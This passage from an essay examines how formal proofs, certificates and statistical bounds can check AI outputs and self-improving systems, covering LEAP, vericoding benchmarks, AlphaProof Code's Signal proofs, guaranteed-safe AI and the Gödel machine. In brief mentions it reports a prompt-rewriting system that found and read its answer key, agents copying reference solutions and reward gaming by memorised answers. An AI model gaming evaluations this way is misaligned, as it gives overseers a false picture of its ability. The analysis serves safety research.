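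The bound of pᵏ applies to a proof written in one go. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would need about 23,000 attempts on average to write a correct proof with 1,000 essential steps. If the proof is split into 20 lemmas of 50 steps each, and Lean checks each lemma separately, the model proves a given lemma in 60.5% of attempts. It then needs about 33 attempts for all 20 lemmas, and each attempt is a twentieth as long as the full proof.

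This saving depends on the checker being sound. Suppose a trained judge replaced Lean and, as in the earlier example, accepted 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. About 94% of the lemmas it accepted would be correct. If its errors were independent, all 20 lemmas in a proof would be correct only about 26% of the time, so about three in four finished proofs would contain a false step. With Lean, splitting a proof into more lemmas does not add this risk.

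The harder part is to find lemmas that are true, easier than the original theorem and sufficient to prove it. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this using general-purpose models with no special training in Lean. The system first tries to prove a theorem directly, by writing an informal argument and translating it into Lean. If that fails, it looks for lemmas.

1. The model drafts a plan in ordinary language that reduces the theorem to several lemmas.
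2. It translates the plan into a Lean sketch, which must prove the theorem completely on the assumption that the lemmas hold. The placeholder "sorry" may stand in only for the lemmas' own proofs.
3. Lean checks the sketch, and a second model reviews whether the lemmas are relevant and really make the problem easier.
4. LEAP repeats the process on each lemma. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another plan.

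LEAP records all this in a graph. A theorem may have several plans, and only one has to succeed, but every lemma in that plan needs a proof. A lemma used in more than one plan appears only once in the graph, so LEAP doesn't have to prove it again. As with Bailey and colleagues' Guide, a mistake by the reviewing model only wastes time.

To test LEAP, Kung and colleagues had Lean experts translate 60 olympiad-style problems into Lean by hand, half easier and half harder. Single attempts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 4.6% of the time on the easier half and 0.2% of the time on the harder half. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 7 of the 60. As part of LEAP, the same model solved 42, or 70%. Harmonic's specialised system Aristotle solved 48%.

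In another test, the unaided model was given a correct informal proof and had to translate it into Lean. It still solved only 7 problems in 128 attempts. Most of the difficulty was therefore in writing long Lean proofs without a mistake, as the pᵏ bound would suggest, rather than in the mathematics.

The method also works on harder problems. On the 2025 Putnam competition, where the median human score was 2 out of 120, LEAP solved all 12 problems, while one-shot attempts solved none. LEAP also proved nine results on Erdős's problems that AlphaProof Nexus had already proved. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes Nexus as having resolved long-standing open problems autonomously, with a computer checking every proof.

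### Benchmarks for verified programs

In September 2025, progress on software still looked slower. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs that provably meet them. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from an informal description.

One task is to add two numbers written in binary. Each number is a list of zeros and ones with the least significant digit first, so [1, 1] means 1 + 2 = 3. The specification requires the result to be a list of zeros and ones whose value is the sum of the inputs' values. For [1, 1] and [1], the program could return [0, 0, 1], which means 4. The model had to write the program and a proof that it meets the specification for lists of every length. On most tasks it had five tries, and it received the checker's error messages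 after each failure.

Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass the logical conditions to an automatic solver, so the model only has to supply hints such as loop invariants, while in Lean it has to build the proof from tactics. Relying on the solver means trusting more software, because no small kernel rechecks its result. The three collections also contained different tasks, so the gap between the languages isn't an exact measure of difficulty. Adding a plain-language description of the task made no significant difference.

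| Benchmark | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, original study | restore missing hints in a Dafny program | 68% |
| DafnyBench, 2025 | the same | 89% for the best model |
| Vericoding, 2025 | write a program and proof in Dafny | 82% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | write a program and proof in Lean | 27% |
| Verina, 2026 | small verification problems in Lean | 100% |
| VeriSoftBench, 2026 | 100 verification problems from real software | 94% |

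Bursuc and colleagues report a rise to 96% on DafnyBench. Tan explains that this figure counts every problem that at least one of the models solved, and that the best single model reached 89%. The last two rows come from *Aleph prover*, Logical Intelligence's page on its specialised prover. On VeriSoftBench, Aristotle scored 69% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 65%, so the choice of prover still mattered for realistic software in mid-2026. Most problems in Verina, one of the collections from which Bursuc and colleagues drew their Lean tasks, concern a single function. A perfect score there does not show how well a prover would handle a program whose parts depend on each other.

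Some of the scores may overstate what the provers can do. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of translated specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. An agent may also find a reference solution and copy it. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) covers leaks of this kind, along with infrastructure errors that can invalidate a benchmark's totals. Such a leak inflates the estimate of what the prover can do on a new problem, but it doesn't cause a wrong program to be accepted, because a copied proof is still valid.

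### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind published a far larger test of verification on software already in use. Over four weeks, five specialists directed AI agents through four stages of work and proved ten theorems about the code Signal uses to encrypt one-to-one chats. Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs that connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

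The first was to write the specification. Researchers and a mix of models turned Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one, according to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The models were Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026).

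The next stage supplied a formal semantics for AArch64, the instruction set of the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones. The semantics of an addition instruction, for example, specifies which register receives the sum and what happens when the sum doesn't fit into 64 bits. With rules like this for each instruction, Lean can treat a compiled program as a mathematical object. The program here had about 140,000 instructions.

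Gemini agents then wrote the 6.5 million lines of proof, about 46 for every machine instruction. At the last stage, gatekeeping, a proof counted only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents also audited the result and marked about 1% of it for people to read.

A careful reader covering 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours to read the 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor rules, which are only one in 250 of the total. A team of five dividing the reading would need 52 hours each.

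### What the theorems cover

Two parts of Signal's protocol are involved. PQXDH is the handshake in which two devices agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. The theorems cover several properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that the two devices agree on.
- Authentication: a message really comes from the person it appears to come from.
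- Forward secrecy: somebody who steals a key today cannot use it to read older messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a break-in, new keys make the conversation secret again, under certain conditions.

Some of the proofs are symbolic. They assume that encryption is perfect, so only the right key can decrypt a message, and determine whether an attacker could obtain the key by intercepting and recombining messages. Others are computational, which is more realistic because the attacker may run any efficient algorithm. These proofs limit the attacker's probability of success, given stated assumptions about the basic cryptographic operations. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. There is a symbolic proof of handshake secrecy against an attacker with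 a future quantum computer.

The agents found no new vulnerability in the code, but they would also have found none if the specification were too weak to rule anything out. DeepMind's researchers therefore restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long before. One made the program store an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two devices reconnected. In both cases the agents proved that the faulty program violated a security theorem. This is much stronger evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, since a prover can also fail on correct code. The test shows that the symbolic specification would have caught these two bugs, but two examples can't show that it would catch most others. Antipov reports that the work also found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, one of the protocol's components.

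The theorems don't cover much of what protects a Signal user. The verified program was a small command-line tool linked to Signal's library, not the mobile app. The proofs leave out group chats, people who use several devices, and side channels, such as the time or power a calculation takes, which an attacker might use to infer a key. They also leave out key generation, which matters because an attacker who can guess the keys doesn't need to break the protocol.

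Bugs can survive in the parts of a program that a proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes two faults found around lean-zip, the compression program with the verified round trip. Both were outside the verified compression code. One was in the module that reads ZIP headers, which had no theorems. The module reserved however much memory an untrusted file specified, without checking that the size was plausible. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

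### The old version as a specification

A self-improving system mostly needs proofs about the code it runs on, which includes GPU kernels, compilers, and training and evaluation programs. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on thousands of threads of a graphics chip at once, for example to multiply two matrices. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Training spends most of its time running these kernels, so making them faster is one of the most direct ways for a system to improve itself.

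An optimisation of this kind seems to come with a ready-made specification, namely the old program. An equivalence proof establishes that

new(x) = old(x)

for every legal input x. Nobody has to describe what the program is for, so most of the sceptics' worries about mistranslation disappear. The proof covers unusual matrix sizes that random tests would probably miss, and if the semantics includes parallel threads, it can also rule out results that depend on which thread finishes first. It doesn't show that the new version is faster, which a timing test can measure. If the old version has a bug, an equivalent new version has it too.

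Exact equivalence is often too strict for numerical code, because computers round. Single precision, the standard 32-bit format for fractional numbers, can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. A program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 twice therefore still gets 16,777,216, but if it adds the two ones together first, it gets 16,777,218. A fast kernel that splits a long sum among many threads changes the order of addition, so its result may differ from the old kernel's in the last digits even though both are acceptable.

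One way round this is to prove that the two programs would agree if they calculated with exact real numbers. Such a proof catches a wrong index or a missing term but ignores rounding altogether, so it would accept a kernel whose rounding errors ruin the result. Another is to prove a limit on the error. When a program adds n numbers in any order, the result differs from the true sum by at most

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

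where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In single precision, u is 1/16,777,216. For the three numbers above the limit is just over 2, and the first order of addition was indeed wrong by 2.

Error bounds of this kind soon become useless with less precise numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, u is 1/256, so the bound for a sum of 257 numbers is as large as the sum of their absolute values. Typical errors are much smaller because individual rounding errors partly cancel, and good kernels keep the running total in a more precise format. But the specification still has to set an acceptable error, and nobody knows exactly how much error training can tolerate.

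A looser specification can also leave a system more room to improve. Lean-zip's theorem requires only that decompressing a compressed file give back the original. The compressed file need not match what an older version would have produced, so the agents were free to change the compression method.

### Compilers and training code

Among the programs in a training pipeline, compilers have the clearest specification, which is that the machine code must behave as the source code prescribes. CompCert, a C compiler, has had a proof of this for years in the proof assistant Coq. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported it to Lean in six weeks. The proof seems worthwhile. According to kirancodes.me, researchers who tested CompCert with randomly generated programs in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. However, CompCert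 produces code for ordinary processors, while most training code is compiled for GPUs by other compilers. Verifying those compilers would also require a formal semantics for the GPU's instructions.

Many individual parts of training code can be specified. One could prove that the program calculates the gradient of the stated loss function (in exact arithmetic), that no test question appears word for word in the training data, or that a run resumed after a crash continues from the same state. For evaluation code, it would be useful to prove that the model under test cannot read the answer key or write to the file of scores. Evaluation code with this guarantee might have stopped the prompt-rewriting system that found and read its answer key. The theorem resembles the secrecy theorems for Signal, so present methods seem able to prove it.

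Whether a change trains a better model depends on the data and on how learning happens to go, as well as on the code. A training program can therefore do exactly what its specification requires and still produce a worse model. No theory predicts the result from the code with any precision. A proof would also need a definition of "better". If it means a higher score on a fixed test, running the test answers the question, and a proof can add only that the score was calculated correctly. If it means better answers to questions that people will ask next year, no one can specify the inputs over which the theorem should hold.

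### The price of a proof

Few prices have been published, but they have fallen a long way. Logical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that Aleph had solved 500 of PutnamBench's 660 problems at an average of about $23 each, with a maximum of $103. The average proof took 2 hours 48 minutes and used 15 lemmas. At that rate a single theorem is cheap, but a million accepted proofs for training data would cost $23 million. Wilf and colleagues kept their costs down by training a small model on short programs.

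Microsoft researchers used AI to verify parts of SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), they estimate that this cost a few dollars per line of Rust, though the cost varied a good deal with the algorithm and the model. At $3 a line, verifying a 1,000-line program would cost $3,000. The compiler step of that length that Namjoshi and Zuck described took more than a person-year of expert work. The two programs are very different, and the estimate does not seem to include the work of the experts who write and review specifications, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

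The proofs for SymCrypt are also mostly short. Proofs of under 100 lines make up more than half of the total volume, only 14 exceed 500 lines, and the longest has about 1,100. One would expect this if agents succeed by dividing the work into lemmas.

Long programs are hard for verification condition generators, which turn a program and its specification into the logical statements that a prover has to establish. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers acknowledge that this step "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants, neither in Lean nor in Rocq (formerly Coq). AlphaProof Code handled 140,000 instructions five months later, so the difficulty can be overcome, but DeepMind has not disclosed the resources this took. Google describes the method as computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software, according to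 VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026).

### When the code changes

A self-improving system constantly rewrites its code, and a proof about the old code does not automatically apply to the new code. How much must be proved again depends on what changed. In Lean, as Bursuc and colleagues explain, one theorem may rely on what another states but not on the details of its proof. Suppose a search program needs a sorted list and gets it from a sorting program. If somebody replaces the sorting method with a faster one, only the sorting program needs a new proof, because the list is still in order and the search program's proof relies on that. If the new version sorts in descending order instead, the search program's proof correctly fails, because the search would no longer work.

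Lean-zip is the best example so far of how this works. Lorica reports a benchmark in which the version optimised by AI agents compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77. Other highly optimised libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory. De Moura told Lorica that a proof lets agents try optimisations that engineers might hesitate to make. For a self-improving system, the time saved on cautious human review may outweigh the work of repairing the proof.

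Proofs about machine code are probably harder to maintain than proofs about source code. The Signal theorems apply to one build of version 0.105.4 of the library. A small edit to the source can make the compiler rearrange instructions in functions that nobody touched, and a newer compiler can change the whole program. Verifying the source code instead, as in the SymCrypt project, would avoid many of the resulting proof repairs, but the compiler would again have to be trusted unless it had its own proof. Nobody has published how much of the 6.5 million lines would remain valid after Signal's next release.

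## Law, science and ordinary language: what can be certified in part

Signal's code will still be a formal object after its next release, but a summary of a patient's condition or a lawyer's letter is not one, and much of what language systems write is of that kind. A proof can still cover part of such a text. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) distinguishes semantic from computational verification and attempts only the latter. Semantic verification would show that an output is true of the world, for example that a diagnosis is correct, and requires a formal model of the world. Computational verification shows that the output follows from stated inputs, whether or not those inputs are true.

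### An answer and its documents

One of Koomullil's certificates is for systems that retrieve documents and write an answer based on them.

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and weights each by importance. A fixed program checks that the claims, put back together, reproduce the answer in a standard wording.
2. Another model compares every claim with every retrieved passage and divides a score of 1 among "supports", "contradicts" and "neither".
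3. The certificate records each claim's highest support score and highest contradiction score. Two thresholds turn these into a label: supported, contradicted, contested (both scores are high) or unknown (both are low).
4. The system may release the answer only if the supported claims carry enough of the total weight, and the contradicted and contested claims carry little enough.
5. Lean checks the highest scores, the labels, the sums and the release rule.

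In Koomullil's worked example, an invented clinical answer, a claim needs a support score of at least 0.70 to count as supported, and a contradiction score of 0.50 counts against it.

| Claim | Weight | Support | Contradiction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.03 | supported |
| Recommended drug | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.04 | supported |
| Dose frequency | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.02 | supported |
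| No allergy to the drug | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | contradicted |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | unknown |

The supported claims have 75% of the weight, so a system that measured only support might release the whole answer, including an allergy claim that its documents contradict.

The certificate can also allow part of an answer through. The system looks for the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies every rule. In this example, each claim must have support, and the drug recommendation also requires a supported allergy check. The system keeps the diagnosis and the dose frequency but drops the drug recommendation, so the answer states how often to take a drug that it no longer recommends. Lean accepts this answer because nobody wrote a rule that the dose depends on the drug.

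The scores in the table are a model's judgements, and Lean checks only what follows from them. Koomullil's design lists each such judgement as a named assumption, so an auditor can ask what evidence supports it. A certificate can also be correct when the answer is false, because it shows only that the answer agrees with the retrieved passages, which may be propaganda.

Koomullil tested the certificate on HotpotQA, a public set of questions with supporting articles, after planting contradictions. The certificate caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. A simpler check based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of good answers to catch as many. These figures come from the fifth version of the test, after Koomullil had rewritten some of the hypotheses. Planted contradictions are also probably easier to detect than natural ones.

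A related certificate proves that each action an agent takes meets its stated preconditions. In a test on a small file system, requiring this certificate blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. The other third had valid proofs because they violated none of the stated preconditions.

A self-improving system that used the grounding certificate would still depend on a trained judge, but the judge would only have to decide whether a passage supports a sentence, not whether a whole answer is good. A person can check that verdict by reading two short texts. Training on the accepted answers would still favour any wording that the judge wrongly accepts.

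### A tax rule

Much of the law consists of rules that people can calculate with. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose using language models to translate statutes into a typed formal language, in which every operation accepts only the right kind of object. A deadline calculation, for example, accepts a date but not a sum of money. Their language extends Catala, a programming language for law built around general rules and their exceptions. Catala has helped find a fault in the software that calculates French family benefits.

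Consider an invented rule. Tax is 20% of income above €10,000, after deducting reasonable travel expenses. For people over 65 the threshold is €14,000, and for blind people it is €13,000. A direct translation of the formula is

tax = 0.2 × (income − expenses − threshold).

To check that the tax is never negative, the checker uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, to look for a case where the tax is below zero. The solver finds that an income of €8,000 with no expenses gives a tax of −€400. Somebody then corrects the program to return zero whenever the formula gives a negative amount. When run again, the solver proves that no counterexample exists, so the tax is never negative for any possible income.

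In Catala, the two higher thresholds are exceptions to the general one. An exception that applies alone replaces the general rule, but two that apply together conflict, as they do for a blind 70-year-old. The checker can find this conflict before any such person files a tax return, but it can't determine which threshold the legislature intended.

Suppose a sighted woman of 40 earns €30,000 and claims €3,000 for first-class train travel. She owes €3,400 if the expense is deductible and €4,000 if it isn't. The checker can prove both figures, and therefore that the dispute is over €600, but it can't determine whether the expense is deductible.

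| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Can the tax ever be negative? | the solver, for all inputs |
| Can two exceptions apply to one person? | the checker's analysis of the rules |
| What does she owe if the fare counts? | a calculation |
| Did she make the journeys? | tickets or witnesses |
| Was first-class travel "reasonable"? | an official or a court |
| Does "income" in the program mean what it means in the statute? | a lawyer who reads both |

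Legal philosophers use the term "open texture" for the difficulty with "reasonable". In H. L. A. Hart's example, a ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but perhaps not bicycles or toy cars. For such questions, Heydari and Leowald offer a weaker guarantee. The checker confirms that a legal argument deals with every required factor, in the right order, and that each conclusion follows from its premises, which a model or a person supplies.

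They expect precedent to shrink the open part of the law. Once a court has barred mopeds because their speed endangers pedestrians, a motor scooter that poses the same danger is barred too. That is plausible, but one of their examples shows a limit. A US appeals court relied on an earlier ruling to decide that a dredge was not a vessel, but the Supreme Court then decided that it was. A certificate based on the earlier ruling would have been valid despite reaching a conclusion that was wrong in law.

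Heydari and Leowald's larger proposal is to train legal models on the checker's verdicts. A translation would earn full credit for passing both the type check and a set of test cases taken from legal commentary, partial credit for passing only the type check, and none for failing it. They describe this reward as "non-gameable in the relevant sense", which seems too strong. A program that always returns zero passes the type check and never produces a negative tax. It would fail the test cases, but another program could pass them by memorising the answers, as the bad sorting program did with its three lists. Heydari and Leowald would also compare the program's structure with that of the statute and translate the program back into plain language. These checks should help, though someone or something must again judge whether the back-translation is faithful.

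All this is still a proposal, and Heydari and Leowald say they have not benchmarked the system against other legal AI. Their best evidence about translation comes from Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, who used GPT-4.1 to turn French tax law into Catala and got valid syntax 88.8% of the time. Valid syntax does not show that a translation is correct, since the formula that charged −€400 could also have been syntactically valid.

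### What a causal theorem assumes

Science has a similar division between theorems and facts. Causal Smith, the system whose agents propose and prove results about cause and effect, relies on a library of 8,179 definitions and theorems that Lean has checked. Many of these state when a calculation on data gives the true effect of a treatment.

Suppose a hospital has these records for a drug.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered, treated | Untreated | Recovered, untreated |
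|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 200 | 90% | 800 | 80% |
| Severe cases | 800 | 50% | 200 | 40% |

Doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases, so it looks harmful in the overall figures, where 58% of treated patients recovered compared with 72% of untreated patients. Within each severity group, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher for treated patients, so averaging over the groups gives an estimated benefit of 10 points.

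The library's theorems justify this kind of adjustment under stated assumptions. The most difficult one, exchangeability, is that among patients of equal severity, who got the drug was unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. Suppose instead that in each severity group, three quarters of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients were young, and that young patients' recovery rate is 40 percentage points higher with or without the drug. Age alone would then produce a difference of 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, so the table would look the same even if the drug did nothing.

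Since both explanations fit every number in the table, no proof based only on the table can establish which is correct. The hospital could get better evidence by recording ages or by running a trial that assigns the drug at random, but a proof checker can't verify that the staff followed the random assignment. Some assumptions are easier to check. Overlap, for example, requires every group to contain both treated and untreated patients, and the table shows that both groups do.

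The strongest result that Tan and Syrgkanis report concerns how accurate such estimates can be when patients fall into many groups. For n patients and d groups, and under the usual assumptions, the smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

1/n + (d / (n log n))².

For 10,000 patients in 100 groups, the first term is far larger, so the number of groups hardly matters. With 10,000 groups, the second term is over a hundred times the first. Earlier methods had errors above the theoretical limit. Causal Smith found a method that closes this gap, and Lean checked the proof that the method achieves this accuracy. The Lean theorem takes as an explicit hypothesis an earlier paper's result that no method can do better. If that result were wrong, the new method's proven accuracy would still hold, but the method might not be the best possible.

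Causal Smith accepted the results of 14 out of 144 runs. It downgraded 59 as sound but not novel enough, and 71 failed. All 14 successes came from runs that tried to fill a specific gap in existing work. The 100 runs that tried to weaken assumptions, compare methods or open up new settings produced no accepted results. Models judged both the novelty of the results and whether each Lean statement matched its informal version. Tan and Syrgkanis did not estimate how often the models were wrong about whether the statements matched.

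Proof can protect one way the system improves, which is by reusing lemmas it has already proved. The accuracy result needed a lemma about random counts that Mathlib lacked, so the system proved it and added it to the library, and the next accepted result on the same question used it. The system could not have added an unproved lemma this way. It also can't add the assumption that some hospital's patients are exchangeable as a theorem, so that assumption must remain an explicit condition.

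### Putting the world into the proof

The most ambitious response is to write the assumptions about the world into a formal model and prove things about the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of systems with three components. A world model describes what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

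Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot provide the same assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars. Powerful AI will create new situations, so developers should expect test conditions to go out of date. For comparison, they cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed better theory.

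An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, first, that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This falls with n in the same way as the chance of writing a long proof without a mistake. The reply therefore works well for short tasks, but for long ones it needs an extremely accurate model.

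People are especially hard to predict, so the world model can allow for a range of human behaviour, with safety required in every case. But if that range includes pedestrians stepping in front of a car at any moment, it may be possible to prove the car safe only when it is parked.

They also suggest that any AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so good enough models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI making a plan has to predict the results of only one course of action, while a guarantee has to cover every output that the verifier might allow. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no one can audit. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

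### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives examples of what verification does today. In one, engineers verified software on the craft that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered bugs in the code, not whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other four-fifths.

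Proof is much harder in biology. One proposed use of guaranteed safety is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Dickson thinks such a proof would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measurement is also difficult because of the amount of data involved, and mapping a millionth of a brain produced 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson also asks how a buyer, even with a perfect proof, would know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes.

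One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make in some of their examples, such as DNA machines that provably cannot produce *certain* pathogens. Meeting that specification requires a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to compare sequences against it, but doesn't require simulating the body. The reply is fair, but this guarantee is much weaker, because a machine that meets the specification could still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

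Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defended the programme in the LessWrong comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones, and that the basic physical laws behind everyday events are known. His own aim is to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware from attack by AI.

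Another commenter accepted that a program could carry a proof of its own behaviour, but objected that it might send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect. The central difficulty seems to be that engineers can often specify what must not happen *to* a system, because they know what it is for, but specifying that it must not harm anything else requires a model of everything else.

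Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. No known method solves all NP-complete problems quickly, but a solution is easy to check once found, so this result is a weak objection to certificates. Dickson's examples are a stronger one. He expected AI to help with proving theorems but not with modelling and measurement. AI provers have since improved enormously, as the proofs about Signal show, but a better prover still doesn't provide the model of a human body that a proof about one would need.

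### Safeguarded AI turns to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest attempt these works describe to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million programme set out to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and supply chains. The programme's founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

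Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, cancelled the part that would have developed specialised models because he expected rapidly improving general-purpose models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The £18 million intended for training models went to software tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids and water systems.

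Nora Ammann, the current director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Some earlier projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme still hopes to reach physical systems as its tools mature, but it ends in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it isn't evidence that the physical applications failed. But the most ambitious part of the guaranteed-safety programme remains largely untested. Ammann's plan for scientific models, such as those of the climate or epidemics, is also more modest than a guarantee about the world. Ammann suggests that the target may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A checker might then confirm that two parts of a climate model don't contradict each other, but measurements would still be needed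 to determine whether either is right.

### Bounds on false claims

Nobody has a world model for a biography or a travel guide, but people can look up the individual claims and count the false ones. Suppose that a system is about to train on a million claims, and reviewers check 1,000 chosen at random and find 30 false. They can then be 95% confident that less than about 4% of the batch, or about 40,000 claims, is false. This bound requires correct reviews and a random sample, but no assumption about the model that wrote the claims. The sample doesn't show which claims in the rest of the batch are false.

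A filter can also limit errors in future answers by using conformal prediction, a method for turning scores into statistical guarantees. A model gives every claim in an answer a confidence score, and the filter deletes claims that score at or below a cut-off q. To choose q, people label the claims in 99 sample answers as true or false. For each answer i, let rᵢ be the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there are none. The cut-off q is the 90th smallest of these 99 values.

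A new answer keeps a false claim only if its value of r is above q. If the new answer and the 99 samples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore exceeds q with probability at most 10%. This limit holds however bad the scores are, although bad scores make the filter delete more true claims.

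The 10% limit is an average over all answers. If one question in ten is medical, every filtered medical answer could contain a false claim and the guarantee would still hold, as long as no other answer contained one. The guarantee would then give a patient no protection. Empty answers also count as free of errors. If the filter deletes everything from 80% of answers, up to half of the remaining answers, which are the ones a system would train on, may contain a false claim.

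The soundness error of an interactive proof, by contrast, applies to every wrong output separately.

| Guarantee | What it covers | Where chance comes in | If the generator changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | this output | nowhere | still valid |
| Interactive proof | each output separately | the verifier's coin tosses | still valid |
| Random audit | the share of false claims in one batch | the choice of claims to check | a new batch needs a new audit |
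| Conformal filter | the average over future answers | which questions and samples come up | needs new labelled samples |

Koomullil conjectures that no system can prove its own confidence scores reliable without labelled data from outside or some assumption about the questions it will face. This is unproven, but the conformal guarantee is consistent with it, since the guarantee depends on both human labels and exchangeability. A self-improving system breaks exchangeability whenever it trains. The new model writes different answers from the 99 that people labelled, and if its training rewarded high confidence scores, its false claims will probably score higher than before. The old cut-off then guarantees nothing about the new model until people label some of its answers.

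## Whether a system can prove that a change to itself is an improvement

A formal proof of an answer stays valid when training changes the model that wrote it, but the proof doesn't show whether the new model is better than the old one.

Suppose a system tries to prove 100 theorems in Lean, and the kernel accepts 40 of its proofs. The system then trains on those 40. The new version proves the same 40 theorems reliably, but it proves only 10 of 100 unseen theorems, where the old version would have proved 25. The system has become worse even though every proof it trained on was correct. Training did this kind of damage in an experiment by Rajput and colleagues.

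A change to the checker is riskier. If the next version has its own faster checker, a fault in that checker would also remove the guarantee on individual outputs. A cautious design would therefore require a proof that the next version keeps the old safeguards and another that it performs better. The first kind of proof exists for a real program, but the second is much harder to get.

### The Gödel machine

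Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It has four main parts:

- A problem solver deals with the environment. It can start out as any ordinary learning algorithm.
- A set of axioms describes the computer's instructions, the program's own initial code, the designers' knowledge of the environment, and a utility function. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, with computing time counted as a cost.
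- A proof searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs about them.
- A checking routine runs a rewrite once the searcher has proved a "target theorem" about it.

The target theorem has the form

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep searching),

where u is expected utility. The machine need not calculate either side, only prove which is larger. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new code.

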